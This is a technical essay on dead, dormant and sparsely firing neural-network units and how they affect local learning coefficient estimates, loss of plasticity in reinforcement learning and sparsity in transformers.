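Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact coefficient, and found the estimates accurate. But linear networks have no activation functions, so their units can't switch on or off.

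### A unit that fires once in 10,000 inputs

Suppose the loss rises as hu²/2 when the weights move a distance u in some direction, so that h is the curvature. Write a = hn/log n. The density along this direction is then proportional to exp(−(a + γ)u²/2), a Gaussian with variance 1/(a + γ). The average rise in loss is h/(2(a + γ)), and multiplying by n/log n gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

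½ · a/(a + γ)

The estimate is accurate for steep directions, where a is much larger than γ and the contribution is close to the correct value of one half, and for exactly flat directions, where a = 0 and the contribution is correctly zero. It is wrong when a is positive but not much larger than γ.

Suppose a unit outputs 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, and the loss is half the squared error. Changing the unit's outgoing weight by u changes the output by u on that one input, so the average loss rises by 0.0001u²/2 and h is 0.0001. The weight's true contribution to the coefficient is 1/2 at every sample size. The table shows what the estimator would return.

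| Examples | Contribution with γ = 1 | Contribution with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 10 million | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The unit looks almost dead at 10,000 examples but live at 10 million. With γ = 1, the estimate reaches half the true value at about 117,000 examples.

These figures use the average curvature over all possible datasets. In a given dataset of 10,000 examples, the unit has a 37% chance of never firing, in which case it is dead for the training loss. If it fires once, that example constrains at most one combination of the unit's weights per network output. The unit with 10 inputs and 5 outputs from the earlier count would have to fire at least three times for the training loss to constrain all 15 of its effective parameters.

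The estimate also depends on how a unit's weights are scaled, even though λ does not. Multiplying this unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises its output on the rare input to 10 and h to 0.01. At 10,000 examples, the outgoing weight then contributes 0.46 to the estimate instead of 0.05, while the curvature along the incoming weights falls a hundredfold. As Lau and colleagues point out, such a change of coordinates alters the volume at any fixed tolerance.

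Small curvature also has sources other than rarely firing units. Trained networks have many Hessian eigenvalues close to zero, and *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues* (2026) attributes them in ReLU networks to approximate symmetries. The estimator undercounts these directions for the same reason.

### Short chains see even less

The formula assumes that the sampler has settled, which takes longest in the flattest directions. For the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and, in several experiments, chains of 3,000 steps. In 3,000 steps, a random walk moves an unconstrained weight by about √(3,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.024, far less than the standard deviation of 1 that the spring would allow.

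With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a direction of curvature 0.0001 would contribute 0.16 to the estimate after a long enough run, but only about 0.00014 after 3,000 steps. Lau and colleagues warn that short chains underestimate the coefficient and advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising. But a few steep directions can account for most of the visible rise, so the loss curve may look level long before the flattest directions have settled.

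The ResNet estimates are therefore more useful for comparing similar networks than as absolute values. Across training runs, the estimate was lower with higher learning rates or momentum, smaller batches, and stronger L2 penalties. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found more dead units with higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger penalties, so dead filters could explain part of the fall in the estimates. Neither experiment shows how much, because neither measured both the estimate and the number of dead units in the same networks.

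### A unit that is barely switched on

A unit can also escape notice by responding weakly. Take the earlier one-unit network again, f(x) = q ReLU(wx + b), with x uniform on [−1, 1], a target of zero and the mean squared output as the loss. Let w be positive and write t = w + b for the largest input the ReLU receives, which occurs at x = 1. If t is small and positive, the unit fires on a fraction t/(2w) of inputs. On those inputs wx + b is spread evenly between 0 and t, so its mean square is t²/3. Multiplying the two gives

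L = q² t³/(6w)

With t = 0.1 and q = w = 1, the unit fires on 5% of inputs, but the loss is only 0.00017. The sampler can resolve differences of about log n/n, which is 0.00092 for 10,000 examples and 0.00012 for 100,000. With 10,000 examples, the network is practically indistinguishable from one that outputs zero everywhere, even though the unit fires on about 500 of them. The loss equals log n/n at about 67,000 examples. It is proportional to t³, so halving t to 0.05 raises that number to about 640,000.

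More data don't always correct the estimate, because the sampler can reach the nearby dead region. If the sampler starts at q = 0, w = 1 and b = −0.9, the unit is live with t = 0.1 and the loss is zero. The true local coefficient there is 1/2, since a small enough neighbourhood contains only live units. But the dead region begins 0.07 away, and with γ = 1 the spring lets w and b move by about 1. The loss doesn't restrict q once the unit is dead, so as n grows, the share of samples with a live unit tends to 0, and the estimate tends to 0 instead of 1/2.

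The theory does not rule this out. To connect the local coefficient with the free energy, Lau and colleagues assume that no other minimum in the neighbourhood is more degenerate than the one they started from, and a barely live unit next to a dead region violates this assumption. They also replace the neighbourhood's hard edge with the spring, and conjecture that the two versions give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

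### When the sampler wakes a dead unit

The sampler can also carry a dead unit out of the dead region. The loss gradient doesn't hold the unit in place, so its incoming and outgoing weights follow a random walk, restrained only by the spring that pulls them toward their starting values. If the unit switches on after its outgoing weights have drifted, it may add a sizeable error to the output.

The dead unit at w = 0.5 and b = −1 has a true coefficient of 0, and the nearest live weights are about 0.35 away. If the spring were the only influence, the unit would be live in 45% of samples with γ = 1 and in 13% with γ = 10. The loss lowers these shares because it penalises live units but not dead ones. If q starts at zero, the estimate with γ = 1 can be at most half of 45%, or about 0.23, which is still clearly above the true value.

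Dead units are less likely to wake in a short chain. With the ResNet step size, the walk would need roughly 600,000 steps to cover a distance of 0.35. A unit with many inputs wakes more easily, though, because the small changes to its weights add up. If it has 500 inputs of size about 1, a change of 0.024 in each weight typically shifts the sum z by about 0.55, enough to cross a margin of 0.5. A longer chain therefore reduces the undercounting of rarely active units but is more likely to wake dead ones.

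### The kink in the theory

The barely live unit shows where a ReLU network violates the standard theory's requirement that the model be analytic. As a function of t, its loss is q²t³/(6w) for positive t and zero for negative t. The first and second derivatives are both zero at t = 0, but the third jumps from 0 to q²/w. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so this loss is not analytic at t = 0. For the same reason, a loss landscape is never analytic across the boundary between a dead region and a live one.

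The volume calculation still works on either side of the boundary and on the boundary itself. But the general theorems are not guaranteed to hold for a neighbourhood that straddles the boundary, and the sampler often explores such neighbourhoods.

Networks with smooth activation functions satisfy the analyticity condition but have a different problem. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers 128 tanh units without biases that must output zero for a single Gaussian input. It splits the network's output into polynomials of increasing degree and finds that the high-degree parts are too small to detect without an enormous dataset. In a sampling experiment, the estimated coefficient kept rising, roughly as (log n)².

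The post originally gave the true coefficient as 64 and concluded that estimates would not reach it at any realistic sample size. A commenter and, by email, Watanabe objected that the true value is much lower, and the author accepted the correction. Kurumadani's counting rule gives an upper bound of about 5.7, so the gap between the estimates and the true value is far smaller than the post claimed. The author maintains the post's main point, that an estimate at realistic sample sizes measures the landscape at a finite resolution and not the singularity itself.

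The same calculation for a nearly dead GELU unit supports this. If its input stays near −5, its output is so small that the curvature along its outgoing weight is only about 2 × 10⁻¹². With γ = 1, the estimate would need about 15 trillion examples to register half of that direction's contribution, compared with tens of thousands for the ReLU unit with t = 0.1. The GELU unit is therefore dead for practical purposes, whatever its exact coefficient.

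### The modular-addition estimates

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, written at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, applied the estimator to networks of about 500 to 8,000 units trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Such networks solve this task with several parallel circuits built from waves of different frequencies. The estimates rose linearly with p, at about 8p. The theoretical minimum for a network with one circuit is 4p, and the paper suggests that the sampler may be exploring solutions that need at least two circuits.

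For comparison, they trained networks on a random operation, which a network can only memorise. Here the estimates grew with the square of p and, up to p = 25, matched the number of memorised examples apart from a constant offset. The estimator could therefore distinguish a general rule from memorisation using only training data. It was also fairly insensitive to spare capacity. At p = 53, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other, and estimates for larger networks were only slightly higher.

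A reader of *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* asked how many of the remaining flat directions belonged to dead neurons, or to "mostly dead" ones that respond to a tiny fraction of the training set. The reader also asked how many depended on the training example, but the comment thread contains no reply to either question.

The estimates alone could not have settled the question. The networks used GELU, so few if any units would have been exactly dead. At p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs of numbers, and if 80% were used for training, as in the memorisation runs, n is about 2,247. By the formula above, with γ = 1, a unit that outputs 1 on a single training pair would add only 0.06 to the estimate through its outgoing weight. That is too little to distinguish a mostly dead unit from a dead one when the estimate is over 400. Recording each unit's activations would have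 been a simple way to tell them apart.

Later exact results do not fill this gap. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for the coefficient in networks with quadratic activations on modular arithmetic, and use them to interpret grokking, the sudden shift from memorising to generalising late in training. These networks have no dead regions of the ReLU kind, because a square is zero only when its input is exactly zero, so a small change to a unit's weights can always make it respond.

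### Dead directions that are not dead units

Some recent work looks for degenerate directions in a network's activations and gradients, without sampling. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, develops the theory, and Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, use it to make measurements. The term "dead direction" is easily confused with "dead unit". A direction is dead in their sense if the Fisher information along it vanishes as the weights approach the minimum. The Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions. If the loss grows as the 2k-th power of the distance t from the minimum, the Fisher information shrinks as t^(2k−2). It does not shrink along an ordinary quadratic direction (k = 1), and it shrinks as t² along a quartic one (k = 2).

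Shirodkar and Narayanan state that their term is unrelated to dead ReLUs. A linear network with two hidden units shows why. Suppose the network must copy the first of two inputs and ignore the second. In one solution, both hidden units output x₁/√2 and the next layer recombines them. Both units are as active as the input, yet there is a dead direction, combining the incoming and outgoing weights of both units, along which a change of size t raises the loss only as t⁴. Shirodkar shows the practical effect in a transformer block with GELU units, where the measured order k was 1.95 along the right combination of weights, close to the true value of 2, but 1.26 along a single coordinate.

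This theory doesn't fit the weights of an exactly dead ReLU unit well, because the loss doesn't grow along them at all. They therefore have no finite order k, and the Fisher information is already zero instead of shrinking towards zero. The contribution 1/(2k) reaches the correct value of zero only in the limit of infinite k.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* describes a way to count dead directions using a matrix G, which records how the gradients at a layer vary together across examples. As the weights approach the minimum, each dead direction makes one eigenvalue of G shrink as the same power of t. The smallest eigenvalue therefore falls at the same rate whether there is one dead direction or four, but the logarithm of the product of all the positive eigenvalues falls twice as fast with two dead directions as with one, and three times as fast with three.

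Shirodkar and Narayanan tested this on linear networks with four to eight layers and targets that were independent of one to four dimensions. Across seven configurations, the rates for two, three and four dead directions averaged 1.96, 3.13 and 3.97 times the rate for one.

This method would probably miss dead units. If the gradients in G are taken before the activation function, as is usual, a dead ReLU unit produces an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and the product leaves out zeros. A companion measure, the smallest singular value of the layer's activations, is too sensitive to dead units, because a single one makes it zero whatever the other units do.

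Comparisons with the SGLD estimate are harder to interpret. On 14 small linear problems with known coefficients, the SGLD estimates averaged 99% of the true value, but Shirodkar and Narayanan had tuned the sampler using that value, so this is weak evidence that SGLD is accurate elsewhere. Their own measures ranked the problems almost perfectly, but so did multiplying the network's width by the rank of its target. They therefore treat the ranking as a basic check and the counting result as the real test.

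They also trained 120 small transformers on modular addition, at four widths from 32 to 256, and analysed the 101 that generalised. Their measures changed with width by many orders of magnitude. The SGLD estimate showed almost no trend, even when they ran the sampler nine times longer at one width, because networks of equal width differed so much. They present this as an advantage of their measures, which were also over a hundred times faster to compute on one trained network. But one would also expect the coefficient to hardly change with width if the wider networks solve the task in the same way and leave the extra capacity unused.

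## Dormant units in reinforcement learning and the loss of plasticity

A network trained on one fixed task can often do without the units it loses. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the task keeps changing, and the network may later need those units. Networks trained this way tend to lose plasticity, meaning that after long training they fit new targets less well than a freshly initialised network would. They also accumulate dormant units. Researchers disagree about whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or only accompany it.

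### Why the targets move

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a standard method for learning to play Atari video games. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Nobody knows the correct values, so the method trains the network towards an estimate,

y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount factor such as 0.99, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Q̄ is an older copy of the same network. If the reward is 0 and the copy values the best next action at 2, the target is 1.98. In the DQN experiments of Sokar and colleagues, a newer copy takes over after every 2,000 updates. If the newer copy values that action at 5, the target for exactly the same experience jumps to 4.95.

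The inputs change too, because a good player reaches parts of the game that a beginner never sees. DQN stores its last million experiences and trains on random batches of them. The replay ratio is the number of updates per step of the game. The default is 0.25, or one update every four steps.

### The dormant neuron phenomenon

Sokar and colleagues first counted units with a dormancy score of zero, meaning they were dead on the batch being checked. The percentage of these units rose steadily throughout training in DQN agents playing DemonAttack and Asterix. It also rose under two other methods, including soft actor–critic (SAC), which they used to control simulated robots. They called this steady rise the dormant neuron phenomenon.

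One experiment tested whether moving targets cause units to go dormant by training a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes through the data. With the correct labels throughout, the number of dormant units fell. When the labels were reshuffled every 20 passes, the number rose, with a sharp jump at each reshuffle. But shuffled labels are also harder to learn than correct ones, since a network can only memorise them, so the comparison changes both how stable the targets are and how hard they are to learn.

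A second experiment separates the two better. Sokar and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so the inputs no longer depended on how the agents played. Dormant units still accumulated with the usual moving targets, but their number fell when the targets were random but fixed. Random targets are hard to learn because they have no pattern, so the change in the targets seems to matter more than their difficulty.

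Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that units also died in ResNet-18 networks trained on fixed labels, but the number of dead units levelled off once the network fitted its data and the gradient noise faded. A learner whose targets keep changing may never reach that point.

Units in the DQN agents mostly stayed dormant once they became dormant, and the overlap between the currently dormant units and those dormant earlier increased during training. Sokar and colleagues also removed every dormant unit they found during training, and the agents played just as well. The removed units would therefore have contributed nothing if they had stayed. The experiment doesn't show whether dormancy itself hurt performance, because agents that kept their dormant units couldn't make use of them either.

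Agents with higher replay ratios had more dormant units and played worse. Sokar and colleagues think dormancy could explain the worse performance but acknowledge that this is hard to establish. More updates also give other kinds of damage more opportunity to build up.

In their most direct test of plasticity, they trained two networks to copy the outputs of a well-performing DQN agent. One network was new, and the other had already trained for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant units. The new network improved throughout, while the pre-trained one got worse and its number of dormant units kept rising. The test shows a loss of plasticity but not its cause, because the networks differed in all their weights, not only in their dormant units.

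### ReDo

Sokar and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage with a method called ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons". It interrupts ordinary training every 1,000 steps and does the following:

1. Compute the dormancy score of every unit on a batch of 64 stored experiences.
2. Select the units whose score is at or below the threshold τ, usually 0.1.
3. Draw new incoming weights for these units from the distribution used at initialisation.
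4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

The fourth step prevents the reset units from disturbing what the network has learned. A dead unit contributes nothing to the output immediately before or after the reset, but it can now learn again. Giving the units random outgoing weights instead led to worse scores because it changed the network's output.

On 17 Atari games, with training limited to 10 million frames, the performance of ordinary DQN agents collapsed at high replay ratios, while agents with ReDo instead benefited from the additional updates. The same was true when a larger residual network replaced the default one. With the number of updates held equal, agents with ReDo at a replay ratio of 1 scored about as well as those at 0.25, after playing a quarter as many frames. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also did better than weight decay or periodically resetting an entire layer.

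Performance collapsed when Sokar and colleagues reset the same number of units at random, or the most active ones, instead of the dormant ones. Dividing the learning rate by four reduced dormancy and improved scores, but less than ReDo did.

### Cause or companion

ReDo provides the best evidence that dormant units do harm, because it intervenes on them instead of only observing them. But some of the results do not fit the simple explanation that a network with many dead units has too few live ones left.

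When Sokar and colleagues made the DQN's layers up to four times as wide, the percentage of dormant units stayed about the same and scores improved only slightly. If half the units are dormant at every width, a layer of 2,048 units has 1,024 live ones, twice the total in the default layer of 512. Yet the wide networks did far worse than a default-width network with ReDo, so the number of live units was probably not the main limitation. ReDo may help because it supplies new units, which can learn features that the old live units no longer learn.

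ReDo worked better with a threshold of 0.1 than with 0, so part of its benefit came from resetting units that still fired. Those units were not trapped in a flat region, and their weights could still affect the loss. Results were similar with leaky ReLU, which gives some gradient even to a unit whose input is always negative. There were only slightly fewer dormant units, performance still dropped, and ReDo still prevented the drop.

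In SAC, by contrast, many units became dormant without apparent harm. Neither removing them nor reviving them made a difference. Sokar and colleagues suggest that the networks were larger than these tasks required. To check this, they shrank the networks controlling a simulated four-legged robot. At half width, the average return was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it. At quarter width, it was 2,016 without ReDo and 2,114 with it. They see some gain from ReDo, but the differences are smaller than the reported spread between runs.

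ReDo also raised the effective rank of the DQN's last hidden layer, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary, from 449 to 471. This is only a 5% increase, measured on a single game.

CReLU, another activation function, outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so one of its two outputs is active unless z is zero. Abbas and colleagues found that it almost entirely prevented the loss of plasticity in their reinforcement-learning experiments, which supports the claim that silent units help cause it. But *PRIME* (2026), a paper that applies reset methods to networks of communication drones, reports that Juliani and Ash found CReLU did not solve the problem for PPO, a method that learns only from recent experience.

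### Plasticity lost without dead units

In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the usual explanations. They repeatedly shuffled the labels of 1,280 MNIST digits and trained the network for 200 epochs on each new labelling. Over 30 runs, networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU lost plasticity, while those with tanh or no nonlinearity did not.

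Leaky ReLU units can't be frozen, so frozen units can't explain the leaky ReLU network's decline. Shrinking updates can't explain it either, since that network's updates grew larger. Low rank was not a reliable sign of plasticity loss, because the tanh network's rank fell without such a loss. When Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that kept the rank high, the leaky ReLU network still got worse, and both its rank and its error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

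The task was deliberately easy enough that even a linear model could fit any of the labellings. The experiment therefore shows that each explanation fails in some cases, but each may still hold in others. The tanh networks did lose plasticity when Lewandowski and colleagues used all of MNIST.

Their own explanation is that the network loses directions of curvature. At the start of each new task, they compute the Hessian of the new loss and count how many of its largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of them all. If few directions have curvature, the network has few ways to adapt. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this count fell as plasticity fell, and regularisers that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature.

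Dead units can reduce the number of directions in which the loss curves. Lewandowski and colleagues approximate the Hessian by summing the outer product of each example's gradient with itself. A dead unit's weights have zero gradient on every example, so they contribute nothing to the sum. But the number of curved directions can also fall when every unit is live, for example when units come to respond in similar ways. Dormancy could therefore be a cause of plasticity loss in some networks and absent in others. However, the evidence mostly shows that curvature and plasticity decline together, which doesn't establish that one causes the other.

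Weight growth could also explain the loss of plasticity, even in a network with no dormant units. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant c can leave the output unchanged, and the gradient then shrinks by a factor of c. *SingularClip* (2026) defines an effective learning rate as the nominal rate divided by the length of the weight vector. Ordinary training steps lengthen that vector, so the effective rate falls and learning eventually stalls. Under plain gradient descent, learning slows more than this definition suggests, because doubling the length of the weight vector also halves the length of the step, which then turns the vector by only a quarter of the angle.

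*Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) notes that the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much each layer stretches its inputs, tend to grow during training and can make the network harder to train. Weight growth does not fully explain the loss of plasticity either. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that it does not necessarily cause the loss. They also found that Adam can become unstable when the task changes, because its running averages still reflect the old task, and that longer training on a first task slows learning on the next.

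### How well dormancy predicts plasticity

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues showed that continual training can degrade a deep network until it does no better than a shallow one. In their benchmark, Continual ImageNet, the network learns to distinguish one pair of image classes, then another, and so on. The pairs are random, so the tasks are equally hard on average and any lasting decline must come from the network.

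Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, trained a convolutional network on 3,000 of these tasks consecutively and compared how well several measures predicted its average accuracy on the next ten. After controlling for the task's position in the sequence, the percentage of dormant units had a correlation of only 0.034 with future accuracy. The correlation was 0.046 for the length of the weight vector and 0.073 for its distance from the initial weights.

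Cheng's own measure did best, at 0.089. It averages the squared gradient, to which dead units add nothing, over artificial images of coloured shapes with random labels. This estimates how much a single small gradient step could change the network's predictions.

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. Removing the effect of task position also removes the long-term decline. If dormant units accumulated steadily and accuracy fell steadily because of them, this analysis would discard most of the evidence. The results show that dormancy poorly predicts which tasks will go better or worse than the trend, but they provide little evidence about what causes the trend.

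Recent work in reinforcement learning also finds that activity is an incomplete guide to which units should be reset. Liu and colleagues score units by their gradients, partly because they report that ReDo failed to restore learning in BRO-net, a more recent architecture with layer normalisation and skip connections. In multi-agent experiments, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) swapped the criteria that reset methods use to choose units, and the methods worked better when they targeted what it calls stagnant units than when they targeted dormant ones. *PRIME* describes a method that resets a unit only if both its activation and its gradient are low, since a unit with low activation but a large gradient may be about to become useful.

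*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed the architecture instead. In large, fully connected networks, dormancy rose and gradients collapsed in the part that estimates future rewards. Large sparse networks, which lack many of those connections, mostly avoided this without resets. They remained more plastic despite having fewer weights, so the number of weights can't be what determines plasticity.

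*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls dormancy and similar measures "correlative indicators", which fits the evidence. Dormant units can reduce plasticity, and reviving them often helps, but plasticity can also disappear while units remain active.

### The rank–plasticity tension

Joudaki and colleagues argue that the same compression that helps a network on its current task makes it worse at learning the next. Late in training on a fixed classification task, the last hidden layer often gives nearly the same activations for every image in a class. With five classes, the activations then cluster around five points, which span at most four dimensions around their average, even if the layer has 512 units. This clustering separates the classes cleanly and tends to accompany good generalisation on a fixed task. But a new task with other classes may depend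 on differences between images that the layer no longer represents.

Low rank alone does not prevent recovery. If 512 live, distinct units happen to vary together, the gradients of the next task can make them vary independently again. Gradient descent cannot do this when most of the units are dead or exact copies of each other, so the argument depends on whether compression produces such units.

For this step Joudaki and colleagues use a theorem about the correlations between units. They measure the diversity of a layer by

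(tr C)² / ‖C‖²

where C is the matrix of correlations, tr C is the sum of its diagonal, and ‖C‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Four uncorrelated units have a diversity of 16/4 = 4, and two pairs of identical units have 16/8 = 2. The theorem states that a nonlinear activation function increases this diversity unless every pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. Joudaki and colleagues conclude that once diversity stops rising, the layer should consist of independent units and copies.

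The theorem compares a layer's weighted sums with its outputs at a single moment and assumes that the sums are normally distributed. It doesn't describe how the weights change during training, so the conclusion about where training leads is plausible but unproven.

The experiments with changing tasks support parts of the argument. Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on a sequence of 40 tasks, each with five classes from the image dataset Tiny ImageNet. As dead or duplicate units became more common, accuracy on the training data fell by an amount that depended on the architecture. Like the other evidence of this kind, these results show that the two trends coincide, but not which came first.

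They also built a wider network by copying a trained network's units, then continued training. With ordinary SGD or Adam, the copies stayed identical, so the additional units added no capacity. In fully connected networks, one step with added noise 1% as large as the gradient began to separate the copies. In vision transformers, a small disturbance also separated them, but not by much. This shows that exact copies can make capacity unusable, but ordinary training may produce units that are only similar, and those are not trapped in the same way.

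### Simple for one task, stuck for the next

The dispute over plasticity affects how to interpret a low local learning coefficient. The earlier network with 10 inputs, 5 outputs and 100 hidden units has a coefficient of 752.5 if all the units are live and 527.5 if 30 are dead. The network with dead units is simpler by this measure, so Bayesian learning on a fixed task favors it unless the fully live network has a sufficiently lower loss.

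If the targets change but the inputs stay the same, the 30 units are still silent on every input, so the new loss is also flat along their weights. Gradient descent has to fit the new targets with the 70 live units. If the new task needs 80, the silent units cannot make up the shortfall.

Other kinds of flat directions can disappear when the targets change. Suppose the 30 units are live but have outgoing weights of zero, as they do after a ReDo reset. Each then adds 2.5 to the coefficient, a third of the 7.5 that a fully used unit would add, so the total is 602.5 instead of 752.5. All 30 units can still begin to learn as soon as the new task produces a gradient, so ReDo restores a dead unit's ability to learn.

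A coefficient measured on the old task therefore cannot determine how plastic the network is. It measures how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the old loss, while plasticity depends on whether gradients from a new loss can move the weights in ways the old loss left free. Gradients can do this for a disconnected live unit but not for a dead one.

### Learning coefficients in reinforcement learning

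*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of the learning coefficient to agents that learn from rewards. Its theorem gives the familiar free-energy formula, with the regret in place of the loss and the number of recorded episodes in place of the number of examples. The regret is the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. The formula predicts that a Bayesian learner should start with simple strategies that have high regret and move to more complex ones as it gathers experience.

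Elliott and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse that has to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In 60% of the episodes the cheese was at a random location, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

Training passed through distinct phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The table shows the estimated coefficient in each phase, averaged over 25 training runs.

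| Behaviour | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, the regret fell and the estimate rose sharply, as the theory predicts. The estimates may be too low in absolute terms, because Elliott and colleagues used a strong spring constant of 200 to hold the samples near the trained weights and multiplied the regret by 1,000. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 0.2 would contribute only half its true value, and shallower directions even less. The theory also assumes an analytic model, but this network uses ReLU, which is not analytic.

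In every run, the estimate slowly declined late in training, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the decline to gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same strategy. Units that die because they are no longer needed for the strategy would lower the estimate.

The softmax function may also explain why the regret becomes flatter. It turns the network's outputs into action probabilities, which reach 0 or 1 only for infinitely large outputs. As the probabilities approach these limits, small changes to the weights affect them less, so the regret becomes flatter even if every unit stays active. Counting the active units at each checkpoint would help separate the two explanations.

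This experiment would not be the best place to look for dormant neurons, though, because the mouse learns from rewards it receives, not from the estimates of an older copy of the network. Its training data still change as its behaviour improves, but it does not have the kind of moving target that Sokar and colleagues identified as the main source of dormancy.

No known experiment tracks dormancy and the learning coefficient in the same reinforcement-learning run. This would be harder with DQN, because the coefficient describes the neighbourhood of a minimum, and DQN's loss is a fixed function for only 2,000 updates at a time, which may be too few for the network to reach one. Researchers could get around this by saving a DQN at several points in training, freezing the older copy that sets its targets, and training each saved network on stored experiences until the loss settles. They could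 then count the dead units, estimate the coefficient, and measure how quickly the same network learns a new set of targets.

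## Sparsity that networks learn because it helps

When units in the reinforcement-learning agents fell silent, the agents lost capacity they could have used for later targets. But silence can also be useful. A unit that detects the word "weather" has to stay off for nearly every other word. A large network may also perform a small task just as well with half its units. Researchers call both cases sparsity, although they affect the loss landscape differently.

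### Sparse firing, unit sparsity and conditional silence

A unit fires sparsely if it is active on few inputs and affects the output on those. A network has unit sparsity if some of its units are dead or removable. A unit is conditionally silent if it is off on every input from one distribution but needed on another. For example, a unit might be off on all prose but active on computer code.

| Kind of sparsity | Exactly flat directions? | Why |
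|---|---|---|
| Sparse firing | usually none beyond rescaling | the inputs that activate the unit constrain its weights |
| Unit sparsity | yes, if the spare units are dead or disconnected | some or all of their weights can't affect the output |
| Conditional silence | yes for the loss on the first distribution, usually not for a mixture of the two | only inputs from the second distribution constrain the weights |

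Rare firing lowers the curvature along a unit's outgoing weight, but the weight still adds one half to the local learning coefficient, as in the earlier example of a unit that fires on one input in 10,000.

The one exception is that an incoming weight is free if it carries a signal only when the unit is off. Suppose each input is one of 1,000 words, coded as a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere, and a unit fires only for "weather". The weight from "school" carries a signal only when the word is "school", and the unit is then off by a margin, so small changes to that weight have no effect. The same is true for the other 998 words. But units inside a language model usually read vectors whose entries are almost all non-zero, so any word that activates a unit involves nearly all its incoming weights.

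In a network with unit sparsity, all the weights of a spare unit are free if the unit is dead, but only its incoming weights are free if it is disconnected.

For conditional silence, the answer depends on which data the loss covers. If a fraction p of the data is code and the rest is prose, the loss is

L = (1 − p) L_prose + p L_code

The prose term is flat along the weights of a unit that fires only on code, so the curvature is p times what it would be on code alone. The weights are free only at p = 0, and at any positive p the unit counts as sparsely firing. Further training on prose alone would give the unit no gradient, so its weights would retain what the network had learned about code unless weight decay shrank them.

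### How few units fire in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which contain the units. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted how many feed-forward units were active for each token in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU units. About half were active at initialisation, but after training the average was 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 units in a layer. In ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, the average after training was 6.3%. Wider networks had a smaller percentage of active units but a larger number of them.

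T5's 2.7% average came from units firing sparsely, not from a few units being always on and the rest dead. Li and colleagues recorded each unit in the first layer over 409,600 tokens. Even the least active unit fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times, and 99% of units fired on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers looked similar.

The sparsity does not seem to depend on the task having any structure. Li and colleagues retrained the image classifier with completely random labels, and separately with images of random pixels. In both cases, every layer had fewer than 10% of its units active. They also trained it on an endless supply of new random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their units active, still far below the half that were active initially.

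They propose that the early steps of gradient descent cause much of the sparsity. For a final layer with activations hᵢ, random outgoing weights aᵢ, and half the squared error as the loss, the derivative with respect to one activation is

∂ℓ/∂hᵢ = aᵢ·(Σⱼ hⱼaⱼ − y)

where y is the target. The outgoing weights are independent and average zero, so every term except the unit's own vanishes on average. What remains is hᵢ times the average of ‖aᵢ‖², which is positive for any active unit. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce the activation. Before the unit has learned anything useful, its output adds only noise, and less noise means a lower loss. The argument applies only at initialisation, because after that the weights depend on the targets.

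Sparse firing can help a network even if that is not why training produced it. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier that kept only the 128 largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. It was about as accurate as the standard network on ordinary images (74.83% compared with 74.85%), and more accurate when 80% of the training labels were wrong (30.80% compared with 25.35%). It was also more accurate on noisy images.

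### Units that never fired on 20 million tokens

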